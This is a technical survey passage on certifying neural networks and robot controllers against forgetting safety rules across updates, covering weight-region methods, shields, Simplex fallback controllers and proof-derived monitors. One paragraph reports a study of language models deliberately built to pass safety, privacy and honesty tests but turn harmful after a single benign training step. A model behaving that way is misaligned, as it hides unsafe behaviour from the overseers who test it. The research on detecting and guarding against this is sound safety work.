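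The InterContiNet algorithm stores a centre and a radius for each weight. For each task, it first trains the centres in the ordinary way. It then fixes them, starts from the widest box that fits inside the previous one, and shrinks the radii until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual training accuracy. Each box lies inside the previous one, so the guarantee for the first task also covers every later network.

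InterContiNet doesn't need a projection, because it writes each new centre as

$$W = W^* + \tanh(\mu)\,\varepsilon^*,$$

where W* and ε* are the old centre and radius. Training adjusts μ freely, but tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the centre can't leave the old box.

The new radius can't exceed the distance from the new centre to the nearest wall. In the two-weight example, w₁ may range from 0.33 to 0.67. If the next task moves the centre for w₁ to 0.4, the new box can extend only 0.067 to either side. Its width then falls from 0.33 to 0.13. A task that moves many weights towards the walls therefore leaves little room for the task after it.

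The chosen fraction sets the balance between remembering and learning. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. A fraction of 95% guarantees that accuracy on that task will never fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. With a fraction of 5%, the guaranteed minimum is below 5%, but the measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout the experiment. The guaranteed minimum can thus be a very poor prediction of actual accuracy, but only the guarantee rules out worse results later.

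Wołczyk and colleagues split several image collections into five tasks of two classes each and measured average accuracy after the last task. In the easiest test, the network is told which task an image belongs to. In a harder test, it isn't told the task and chooses between two answers. In the hardest, it chooses among all ten classes. The table compares InterContiNet with elastic weight consolidation and with Learning without Forgetting, a penalty that discourages the network from changing its old answers on the new data.

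| Test | Elastic weight consolidation | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task known | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits, two answers | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits, ten classes | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, task known | 67.3% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two answers | 70.3% | 77.0% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
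| CIFAR-10 photographs, ten classes | 11.8% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet mostly matches or beats elastic weight consolidation and also guarantees a lower limit on accuracy. But an accuracy of 40.7% on ten digits would be useless in practice, even with that guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the training examples, so accuracy on new examples can be lower. The program uses running averages over the last few batches to decide when to stop shrinking the box, so a strict guarantee would need a final calculation over the whole training set. The method excludes batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales values using statistics of recent data, because nobody can bound those statistics in advance. The region may also eventually shrink to nothing, although in one test the network was still learning after 20 tasks.

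Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024), in *HINT*, argue that InterContiNet struggles because it is hard to keep boxes overlapping in as many dimensions as there are weights. They represent each task by a short list of numbers, put the box around that list, and train a second network, a hypernetwork, to turn the list into weights. This gives much better accuracy than InterContiNet. But the hypernetwork's own weights change with every new task, and only a penalty, applied at the centre and two ends of each old box, keeps its outputs for earlier tasks from changing. Krukowski and colleagues say the guarantee against forgetting survives, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the method not strictly sound because no hard limit applies to the hypernetwork's weights.

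### Searching for a larger region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues separate the search for a region from the training. Their method takes any trained network and looks for what they call a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

$$\text{for every } \theta' \in T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{old task}}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta,$$

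where φ scores mistakes and δ is the highest acceptable average, as in their definition of a δ-safe update. Projecting every update onto T makes any learning algorithm δ-safe. A region that contains only θ also qualifies, but it forbids all learning, so they look for the largest one:

$$\max_T\; \text{size}(T) \quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{\theta' \in T}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\theta', x_i, y_i) \le \delta.$$

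Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic network. The method therefore considers only boxes and replaces the worst average error with its interval bound. The bound may overstate the error but never understates it, so a region that passes is safe on these examples, though a larger safe region may exist.

The search then works with a single expression,

$$\text{size}(T) + \lambda\,\big(\delta - \text{bounded error over } T\big).$$

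The search alternates between moving the walls of the box to increase the expression and adjusting the penalty λ, which rises while the bounded error exceeds δ and falls when the error is below δ. If the box grows too large, λ rises until shrinking the box increases the expression. Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search uses the average probability of the correct class instead. When the search stops, the program calculates the certified accuracy of the final box, so a poor search may return a small box but can't cause an unsafe one to be accepted.

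These boxes need not be symmetric. In the two-weight example, raising either weight only increases the output, so neither weight needs an upper limit. InterContiNet's boxes let each weight move equally far up and down, so they would rule out larger values that are also safe.

A large region is not always useful. In one search, the region kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the regions that let the network learn the next task best appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search widens the ranges allowed for weights that have little effect on the output, while leaving almost no room to change the weights that affect it most, which the next task may also need.

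Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. For one linear output with p weights and a margin m to spare, the symmetric box with the greatest volume lets weight i move by

$$\alpha_i = \frac{m}{p\,|x_i|}.$$

A weight with a tiny input gets a very wide range, while weights with large inputs get very narrow ones. Measuring the box by its total width instead of its volume makes the ranges even more uneven. In the two-weight example, w₁ would get the whole margin and could move by 0.5, and w₂ couldn't move at all.

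Their remedy is to save several regions at intervals during the search. An update can then move to the nearest saved region, or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data. Each region has its own certificate, so this choice affects how much the network learns but does not affect safety.

A few examples from the expected next task help more. In a test with two pairs of digits, accuracy on the second pair was 20% with an ordinary region. When the search used examples from the second pair to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied a lot between runs. Without those examples, the best setting reached 39%. Freezing 95% of the weights left too little room to learn, and accuracy fell to 7% or less. If the developer guesses the next task wrongly, the network may learn it poorly, but the guarantee for the old task still holds.

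### Several tasks

For a sequence of tasks, the method computes a region after each one and keeps only the overlap. If w₁ may range from 0.33 to 0.67 for the first task and from 0.30 to 0.45 for the second, it may range from 0.33 to 0.45 from then on. The overlap always contains the current weights, because they lie in both regions, but it can become too small for further learning. If the network can't reach the required accuracy on the new task while staying inside the old region, the method can't certify a second region there.

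If the developer has stored examples of the old tasks, they can instead compute a new region around the current weights. This can restore some of the room lost to repeated intersections, but it requires a new proof, so it saves less work over checking the network again.

### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the five-task digit test with a small convolutional network. They plot certified and measured accuracy over 100 runs but do not give the exact values. When the network was given the task's identity, every method did well. In the harder tests, average accuracy declined as tasks accumulated, with or without a guarantee, and the new method stayed competitive with the methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet's regions often collapsed. Storing 15,000 old examples greatly improved accuracy, but that is a quarter of the training set.

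Learning two tasks involving digits took 43 seconds with this method, including 13 seconds to search for a region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet took 70.

For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then retrained only its last part. This part is the final linear layer in the main text, but a small classifier on top of ResNet18's output in the appendix. Either way, the layers that recognise shapes and textures stayed fixed. This avoids loose bounds in the deep part of the network, but the network could not learn a new task that needs different visual features.

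The language tests had the same limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used models from five companies to turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single linear layer on those numbers to recognise hate speech. They then adapted the layer to five other collections of text while requiring a minimum accuracy, averaged over the two classes, on the original collection. Measured accuracy on the original task stayed above the certified minimum, as it must if the proof is right, and accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint. Tests that adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages gave similar results.

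These results are useful for classifiers built on fixed language models, but they don't show that the method can protect the behaviour of a language model whose own weights change.

Passing tests before an update doesn't guarantee that a model will be safe afterwards. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained language models that passed standard safety, privacy and honesty tests but, after one training step on harmless data, answered harmful requests and leaked information they were supposed to have forgotten. They conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update. A safe region for such a model would have to exclude the weights produced by that step, but current interval bounds are probably too loose to find a useful region in a model with three billion weights.

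The calculation can also start from the training process. Sosnin et al., in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, bound all the weights that training could reach if an attacker altered part of the data, and then bound the worst behaviour over those weights. This doesn't restrict learning, but the developer needs the training data and a limit on what the attacker can do. A safe region requires neither because it covers any data.

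### The margin for a finite sample

A certified accuracy applies only to the examples used to compute it. To extend it to the old task in general, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract the same Hoeffding margin as for ordinary test results, which is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 99% confidence. A certified accuracy of 85% on those examples therefore supports a claim of at least 80.2% on the task.

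For each of the 1,000 examples, the program records only whether the whole region passes. The ordinary margin covers all of the infinitely many networks in the region at once, because these records are independent yes-or-no results about a single fixed region.

The inequality requires a fixed region, so it no longer applies if the search used the same 1,000 examples to shape that region. The search expands the region until those examples only just meet the limit, so it favours regions that suit them better than other examples. The network may also have trained on them, which would add to the bias. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the examples must be held out from training, but their published algorithm gives the search the same data that trained the network. A certificate produced that way is valid for those examples, but the 4.8-point margin does not turn it into a guarantee for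 new ones.

A simple fix is to find the region with one set of examples and certify it with a separate set, untouched until then. If the search produces ten regions and the developer wants to choose among them after seeing their certificates, the developer can divide the 1% risk among them, which raises the margin only from 4.8 to 5.9 points. Small samples are a bigger problem. The version with stored data computes a region from 200 examples per old task, and certifying one with 200 fresh examples would require a margin of 10.7 points.

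Even a correct margin no longer applies once the robot's working conditions differ from those in the sample.

### A region for a safety rule

Both region methods protect average accuracy, which can hide a failure in a rare and dangerous situation. SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues, applies the same search to a rule that must hold in every listed situation. The resulting region, which they call a Rashomon set, protects a policy that learns through rewards, such as the one that crosses the frozen lake.

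The developer must first provide a function that labels each action in a given state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A program then lists every critical state, meaning every state with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions. For the lake, the developer only needs to supply a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe".

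The policy gives each action a probability, and the rule requires the most probable action to be safe. That is a yes-or-no condition with no gradient, so the search uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state, the total must satisfy

$$\sum_{a \text{ safe}} \pi(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{1+M} \quad\text{in every critical state } s,$$

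where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

This threshold is enough for a state with M safe actions. Their average probability exceeds 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most probable action. States with fewer safe actions need only a lower threshold, so this one covers them as well.

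There are four moves on the lake. If three are safe, the threshold for their total probability is 75%. A lower total wouldn't guarantee a safe choice. For example, safe moves with probabilities of 24%, 23% and 23% add up to 70%, but the policy would choose the unsafe move, which has 30%. The condition is stricter than necessary. If two safe actions have 45% and 15% and an unsafe one has 40%, the policy chooses safely but fails the threshold of 67%. To let more safe policies pass, the program can sharpen the probabilities before applying the threshold, which increases the top action's lead without changing the order.

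If the lower bound on the total exceeds M/(1 + M) for every policy in the box, they all choose a safe action in every critical state. Training clips the weights to the box after each step, so the guarantee also covers every intermediate policy. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, every critical state has at least one safe action, the old policy itself passes the threshold, and the system always takes the most probable action.

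The table adds SafeAdapt and the rewards to the earlier frozen-lake results. Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Update | Rate of safe runs, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

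SafeAdapt kept every run safe without losing reward on the new lake. In one of the ten runs, the agent no longer reached the goal on the old lake. The theorem allows this because standing still or walking in circles doesn't break any rule about holes.

The apple game shows the same gap more clearly. The old policy scored 1.96 on the old game before the update. After the update, SafeAdapt and plain fine-tuning both scored 0.91 on that game, so SafeAdapt still avoided the poison but apparently collected only one of the two safe apples. Both methods scored 0.96 on the new game.

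The extra input that identifies the lake may also partly explain the equal rewards on the new lake. If that input is zero on the old lake, its weights have no effect there, so the region can leave them almost unrestricted and training can use them to learn the new route.

On larger lakes, the constraint began to lower the success rate on the new task. On the eight-by-eight lake, SafeAdapt reached the new goal at a rate of 0.88, while the unprotected methods always reached it. (A rate of 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs, although the table lists ten runs.) SafeAdapt also kept every run on the old lake safe, compared with none for plain fine-tuning and 12% for elastic weight consolidation.

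### Limits of the guarantee

SafeAdapt has to list every critical state, which is easy for a lake with 64 squares. ACAS Xu has five continuous inputs. Taking only 100 values of each gives ten billion combinations, and the proof would still not cover the inputs between them. In principle, interval bounds can handle a range of inputs and a range of weights together, so one calculation could cover the whole input box of property 3. The bounds would be looser than for single inputs, and neither group tested this. For now, the region methods protect either an average over examples or a rule on a small grid.

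The labels also cover only the next step. This is enough on the lake, because an agent next to a hole can always turn away. But a car at high speed may be unable to stop even ten steps from a wall. The labels would need to account for stopping distance and mark a delay in braking as unsafe well before the car nears the wall. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield that takes later steps into account.

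The assumption that the system always takes the most probable action excludes exploration, but reinforcement learning normally samples actions at random to discover better ones. With a threshold of 75%, the unsafe actions may together have a probability of almost 25%, and possibly more before the sharpening. A robot that explores in its old surroundings could therefore break the rule even though its weights stay in the safe region. The developer would have to turn exploration off there or restrict it to a simulator.

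Loose bounds are a problem for every method in this family. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the early layers contribute most to the looseness, so the search tends to give them tiny ranges. In a deep network, the early layers may be practically frozen, leaving only the last layers able to learn. Tighter bounding methods take more computing. SafeAdapt's networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons. Wang and colleagues also kept part of their robots' policy fixed, but the part that learned was far larger than any network in these tests.

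The region covers only changes to the weights. A new camera, different input scaling or an extra layer changes the function that the weights compute, so the developer has to repeat the proof.

It also doesn't cover hazards in the new task, which need their own specification. The developer can't add the new lake's holes to the specification before training, because the search needs a starting policy that is already safe, and the old policy was never trained to avoid those holes. Once the agent has learned to avoid them, the developer can certify a second region and intersect it with the first. Until then, the agent needs another safeguard, such as a shield.

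## Shields, monitors and fallback controllers around a learner

All the methods so far protect a rule by checking or restricting a network's weights, which limits them to fairly small networks. The alternative is to let the weights change freely and have a shield, or a similar component outside the learner, check each action before the machine carries it out. The proof for this component doesn't depend on the weights, so it remains valid after every update, whatever the learner's size. It does require a model of the environment and accurate information about the environment's current state.

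### Computing a shield as a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule in linear temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the system chooses actions, the environment may do anything the model allows, and the system loses if the rule is ever broken. The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid losing afterwards, whatever the environment does.

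Suppose a warehouse robot works in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Square 1 is a dead end, and a side bay opens off square 2. A forklift starts on square 4. In each round the robot stays or moves one square, and then the forklift stays or moves one square to the left. The forklift can't enter the bay. The robot must never share a square with the forklift.

The program works backwards from the collisions:

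- With the robot on 1 and the forklift on 2, the robot has lost. If it stays, the forklift may drive into it, and if it moves right, it drives into the forklift.
- With the robot on 1 and the forklift on 3, it has also lost. If it moves to 2, the forklift may meet it there, and if it stays, the forklift may advance to 2.
- With the robot on 1 and the forklift on 4, it can still move to 2 and then into the bay.

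Another pass finds no more lost positions, so the search stops. The remaining positions are called the winning region, and the shield permits only moves that are certain to stay inside it.

| Robot's position | Forklift on 4 | Forklift on 3 | Forklift on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | right | lost | lost |
| Square 2 | stay, enter bay | enter bay | collision |
| Bay | stay, leave | stay | stay |

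When the robot is on square 2 and the forklift is on square 4, the shield blocks a move to the left, even though the move would leave two empty squares between them. If the forklift then advanced immediately, the robot could no longer reach the bay in time. SafeAdapt's labels would permit this move because they cover only one step ahead.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

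A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. The second arrangement also works with a learner that wasn't designed for a shield. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Rewards alone can hide such failures. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent on a grid with lava earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

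The main difficulty is building the model. The corridor has only a handful of positions, but a robot and three forklifts on a floor of 100 by 100 squares can be arranged in 10¹⁶ ways. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule, such as the robot's cargo, but someone has to decide what is safe to leave out.

### Shields that adapt

A fixed model must allow for everything the environment might do, so a shield built from it may block harmless actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a model of the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. As the agent gains experience, the method estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield.

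Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the developer accepts at most 20%. A cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and permits it. The cautious choice is safer, but it may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the range. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single probability to within 10 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 265 trials.

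Such a shield limits risk without removing it. It calculates risk over a fixed number of future steps and doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up over a long run. If no action meets the limit, it permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment doesn't change, so their shield adapts only to better knowledge of it.

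Other shields respond to actual changes in the environment. The one in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers hidden properties of the environment while the agent acts, and blocks actions when its predictions are too uncertain. It was tested only in simulation, where it reduced safety violations.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, revise the specification itself when an assumption behind it fails. Their example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules. The program then pauses the learner, revises the specification and builds a new shield.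 The revised rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane.

The table shows what happened once high water and methane could occur together. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that satisfied the revised rules | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% | none |
| Learner with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
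| Fixed controller built from the revised rules | −1,018 | 100% | not applicable |

The adaptive shield reduced reward only slightly and kept every run within the revised rules, which now allow the mine to flood while methane is present. That is probably the right priority, but a program chose it rather than a person. Pausing the learner is also easier when it controls a pump than when it controls an aircraft.

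### A simple controller in reserve

In continuous motion, a developer can often avoid solving a large game by proving that one simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, is safe. The Simplex design does this with three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system and may be too complex to verify. A baseline controller is simple and proven safe from a known set of states, called its recoverable region. A decision module switches to the baseline controller whenever the next action would take the system out of that region.

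In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, and then hands control back to it.

They tested this on a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance at full speed is

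$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.8^2}{2 \times 1.6} = 0.2 \text{ metres}.$$

The rover must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and Phan and colleagues add 1 centimetre for gaps between its sensors. At full speed it therefore needs 0.41 metres of free space to stop in time. Before each action, the decision module simulates the next tenth of a second. If too little space would remain, the baseline controller brakes to a stop, turns the rover to a safe direction and drives that way until the network can take over. The network gets control back only when there are 0.81 metres of free space, which prevents the two controllers from constantly alternating.

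While the baseline controller drives, the network runs in shadow mode. It keeps proposing actions, a simulator predicts where each would have led, and training penalises the dangerous ones. Nobody has to verify the retrained network, because the decision module still checks its actions.

The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the unprotected network from 1,000 starting points.

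| Result of the run | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations where the network had just made a mistake.

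Phan and colleagues' second test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller can turn the pump off but can't remove insulin already in the body, so the switch has to happen well before blood sugar falls too low. They deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it did so in none. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a similar retraining step but proves the baseline controller safe in a different way.

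### A student and a teacher on a real robot

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) apply the design to a four-legged robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator. They call the learning network the student, the verified controller the teacher and the decision module the coordinator.

The coordinator reduces the robot's state to one number,

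$$V(s) = s^\top P s,$$

where s lists quantities such as the errors in height and speed, and the matrix P sets how much each one counts. V is 0 when the robot does exactly what its commands require. The robot is safe as long as V is at most 1. When V reaches 0.65, the teacher takes over for ten control steps and steers the robot back towards the middle of the safe set. Its actions also replace the student's in the stored training data.

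The teacher recalculates its control rule for the robot's current state, typically in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. It runs continuously, so an action is ready when the coordinator needs one. Cao and colleagues prove that the robot then stays within the safe set if the error in the teacher's physical model changes only gradually with the robot's state. Their theorem applies only once the teacher is in control, so the gap between 0.65 and 1 must also be wide enough that no single action by the student can cross it.

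Cao and colleagues trained the student in simulation at 0.6 metres per second, then set the real robot's target speed to 0.35 metres per second. On the real floor, the trained policy broke the safety limits, as did a version that continued learning for 20 episodes of 15 seconds without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits from the first episode. In the twentieth episode, they switched the teacher off, and the student walked safely on its own.

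Five minutes of learning on a real robot is encouraging, but it's a small test of a claim of "lifetime safety". The results are plots of selected episodes, with no count of failures over many runs. A simulated test of a cart balancing a pole, with friction outside the range used in training, showed the same pattern.

### Monitors derived from a proof

The rover's braking rule came from a formula for stopping distance. A theorem prover can derive such rules from a model of the physics and prove that they are enough. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before position e. The train is at position x with speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it chooses again at least every T seconds. The proof permits acceleration only if

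$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers while accelerating, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the train needs about 230 metres. A monitor checks the inequality before each decision and orders the brakes if the inequality doesn't hold. Otherwise, the learner can choose its own actions to save time or energy.

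*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) adds a model monitor alongside the controller monitor, which checks whether the proof permits the next action. The model monitor checks whether the system's last movement matched the model's equations. If a train brakes at 0.8 where the model predicts 1, the proof no longer applies to that train, and the model monitor can detect the mismatch from the measurements.

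Fulton and Platzer prepare for such differences with verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its proof and return a changed model with a new proof. Suppose a robot's model contains a stationary obstacle, and the designers want to allow for one that moves in a circle. The update adds equations for the circular motion, changes the control rule so that the robot keeps its distance from the whole circle, and adds the corresponding steps to the proof. A theorem prover then checks the new proof. Other updates add a disturbance to the equations or replace an unknown constant with a measured value. These updates take a lot of computing, so engineers would usually prepare the models before the system enters service.

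In operation, the system starts with several models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can command a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, but its brakes may deliver 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that amount.

| Braking strength | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 metres |
| 1 | 33 metres |
| 1.5 | 22 metres |

At first the car must keep 67 metres from a stationary obstacle. It then brakes lightly, with a command of 2 metres per second squared, and measures a deceleration of the same size. Only the middle model fits this measurement, so 33 metres is now enough. One version of the algorithm chooses safe actions specifically to rule out models.

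Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds only if one of the models is accurate. In a simulated cruise-control task with an unknown factor, their method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204.

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with one proof that contains adjustable bounds. For the train, the proof might use a lower bound on braking strength. The bound starts low and rises as measurements come in, and the same proof covers every value. Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The developer caps the sum of these chances, for example at one in ten million per run, and the system can't tighten its bounds further once it reaches the cap. The system must also choose which measurements to combine before it sees their values, so that it can't pick the most favourable ones.

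| Simulated task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The fixed shield was too cautious to be useful in the bridge task, because the robot never learned where it could cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot earned close to the unprotected learner's reward or more, except on the hill. The adaptive shield added at most 15% to the computing time during training.

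### World models that the agent learns

All these methods still need someone to write the equations, which is hard to do for a busy warehouse. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen after each action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and that they keep measuring how far those models differ from reality.

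Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. It finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier that checked the rule against this model would approve the shortcut. Delgrange therefore wants the model to include a measure of how reliable it is in each area, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. An update to the robot's policy would take effect only if it were an improvement under every model that fits the data.

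If the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a small program that describes the new situation. A verifier would check the program against the specification, and the language model would correct it until it passed. This checks whether the program is consistent with the specification but not whether it is accurate, so a program that leaves out the forklifts could pass. Delgrange also lets the language model revise the specification, so the rule against collisions would need protection from revision.

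The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiments. In an earlier study, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), an agent learned a model of its environment and used it as a shield. The basic problem was that the shield's safety depended on the model's accuracy, and without prior training the agent had to visit unsafe states to identify them. A robot near people would have to do that learning in a simulator, so the shield's safety would also depend on the simulator's accuracy.

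### Does a shield hide forgetting?

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can mask forgetting. As long as the shield's proof applies, this does not matter to people near the robot, who care about what it does, not what its network would have done without the shield.

The reply is weaker when the shield can fail. Suppose a shield misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, and the learner makes such a proposal once in 10,000 steps. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe action gets through about once in 100 million steps. If an update causes the learner to make dangerous proposals once in 100 steps, that rate rises a hundredfold to once in a million steps, although nobody may have seen a violation yet.

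Learners can come to rely on shields. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable action in the training data with a safe one. When tested without the shield, these networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, on average within about the first 15 of 500 steps. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable proposals made none. In *ShieldNN* (2020), simulated cars hit more obstacles when the experimenters switched the shield off after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) recommends fading a shield out gradually so that the learner experiences some of the consequences of its mistakes. This is acceptable only where a mistake does no serious harm.

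Cao and colleagues' student also trained on replaced actions, but it walked safely without its teacher. One likely reason is that its reward fell whenever the robot moved towards the edge of the safe set. A developer who wants a learner to stay safe without its shield should therefore penalise it during training for actions the shield has to correct.

Forgetting a safety rule can also make a shielded system less useful. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that adding a shield only after training can hurt performance, because the learner may have settled on an unsafe strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. An update that makes the learner forget a safety rule could have the same effect. For example, the shield might keep a delivery robot safe but stop it so often that it makes few deliveries.

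### Intervention rate as a warning sign

If a shield suddenly overrides a larger share of actions after an update, the learner has probably forgotten something. But a low override rate doesn't show that the learner is following the rules. In the mine-pump experiment, a weaker fixed shield overrode just 1% of actions because it enforced only part of the specification, and none of its runs satisfied the rules.

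The rate can also change when the learner hasn't. It rises if the warehouse gets busier, and it falls if an adaptive shield becomes more permissive. A fairer comparison would run the old and new networks on the same recorded situations, with the same shield, and count how many of each network's proposals the shield would block. Engineers can do this before release, without moving a robot. The recordings should include rare situations, such as the head-on encounters of property 3, because a network can lose the ability to handle these while its rate in everyday situations stays the same.

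Measuring the rate of rare interventions also takes many runs. If an update doubles the true rate from 8 to 16 per 1,000 runs, 100-run tests would show on average about one intervention before the update and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even a shield that never fails enforces only its own rule. In *ShieldNN*, cars trained with the obstacle filter hit the kerb more often than cars trained without it.

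### When the model is wrong or the sensors fail

The train above needs 230 metres if its brakes deliver 1 metre per second squared. If wet rails reduce this to 0.8, a train that accelerates with exactly 230 metres left will overshoot by about 52 metres, even though its monitor approved the decision and its proof is correct. Georgescu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a submarine game when they made oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield, which was still using the old rate, failed in every test run. The adaptive shield detected the change and kept the submarine supplied in every run.

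Some shields stop restricting the system once their model has failed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the system counts as having won once the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield then permits every action. The basic algorithm in Fulton and Platzer's paper permits any action that is safe under every remaining model, so it also permits every action when no model remains. This happens if the car's true braking strength is 0.4, because the first measurement rules out all three models. Both choices make sense in a proof, which only covers cases where its assumptions hold. In a real machine, a developer should add a rule that switches to the most cautious fallback available and calls a person when the model fails.

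Sensors are the other weak point. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the full state of the system. Their rover has 32 distance sensors, and its obstacles are round and at least half a metre wide. At the distance where the rover must start braking, the gaps between neighbouring beams are nearly 5 centimetres wide, so the sensors could miss a thin table leg. In the original submarine game, the learner had to work from the picture on the screen, but Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs directly from the simulator, which a real submarine would not have.

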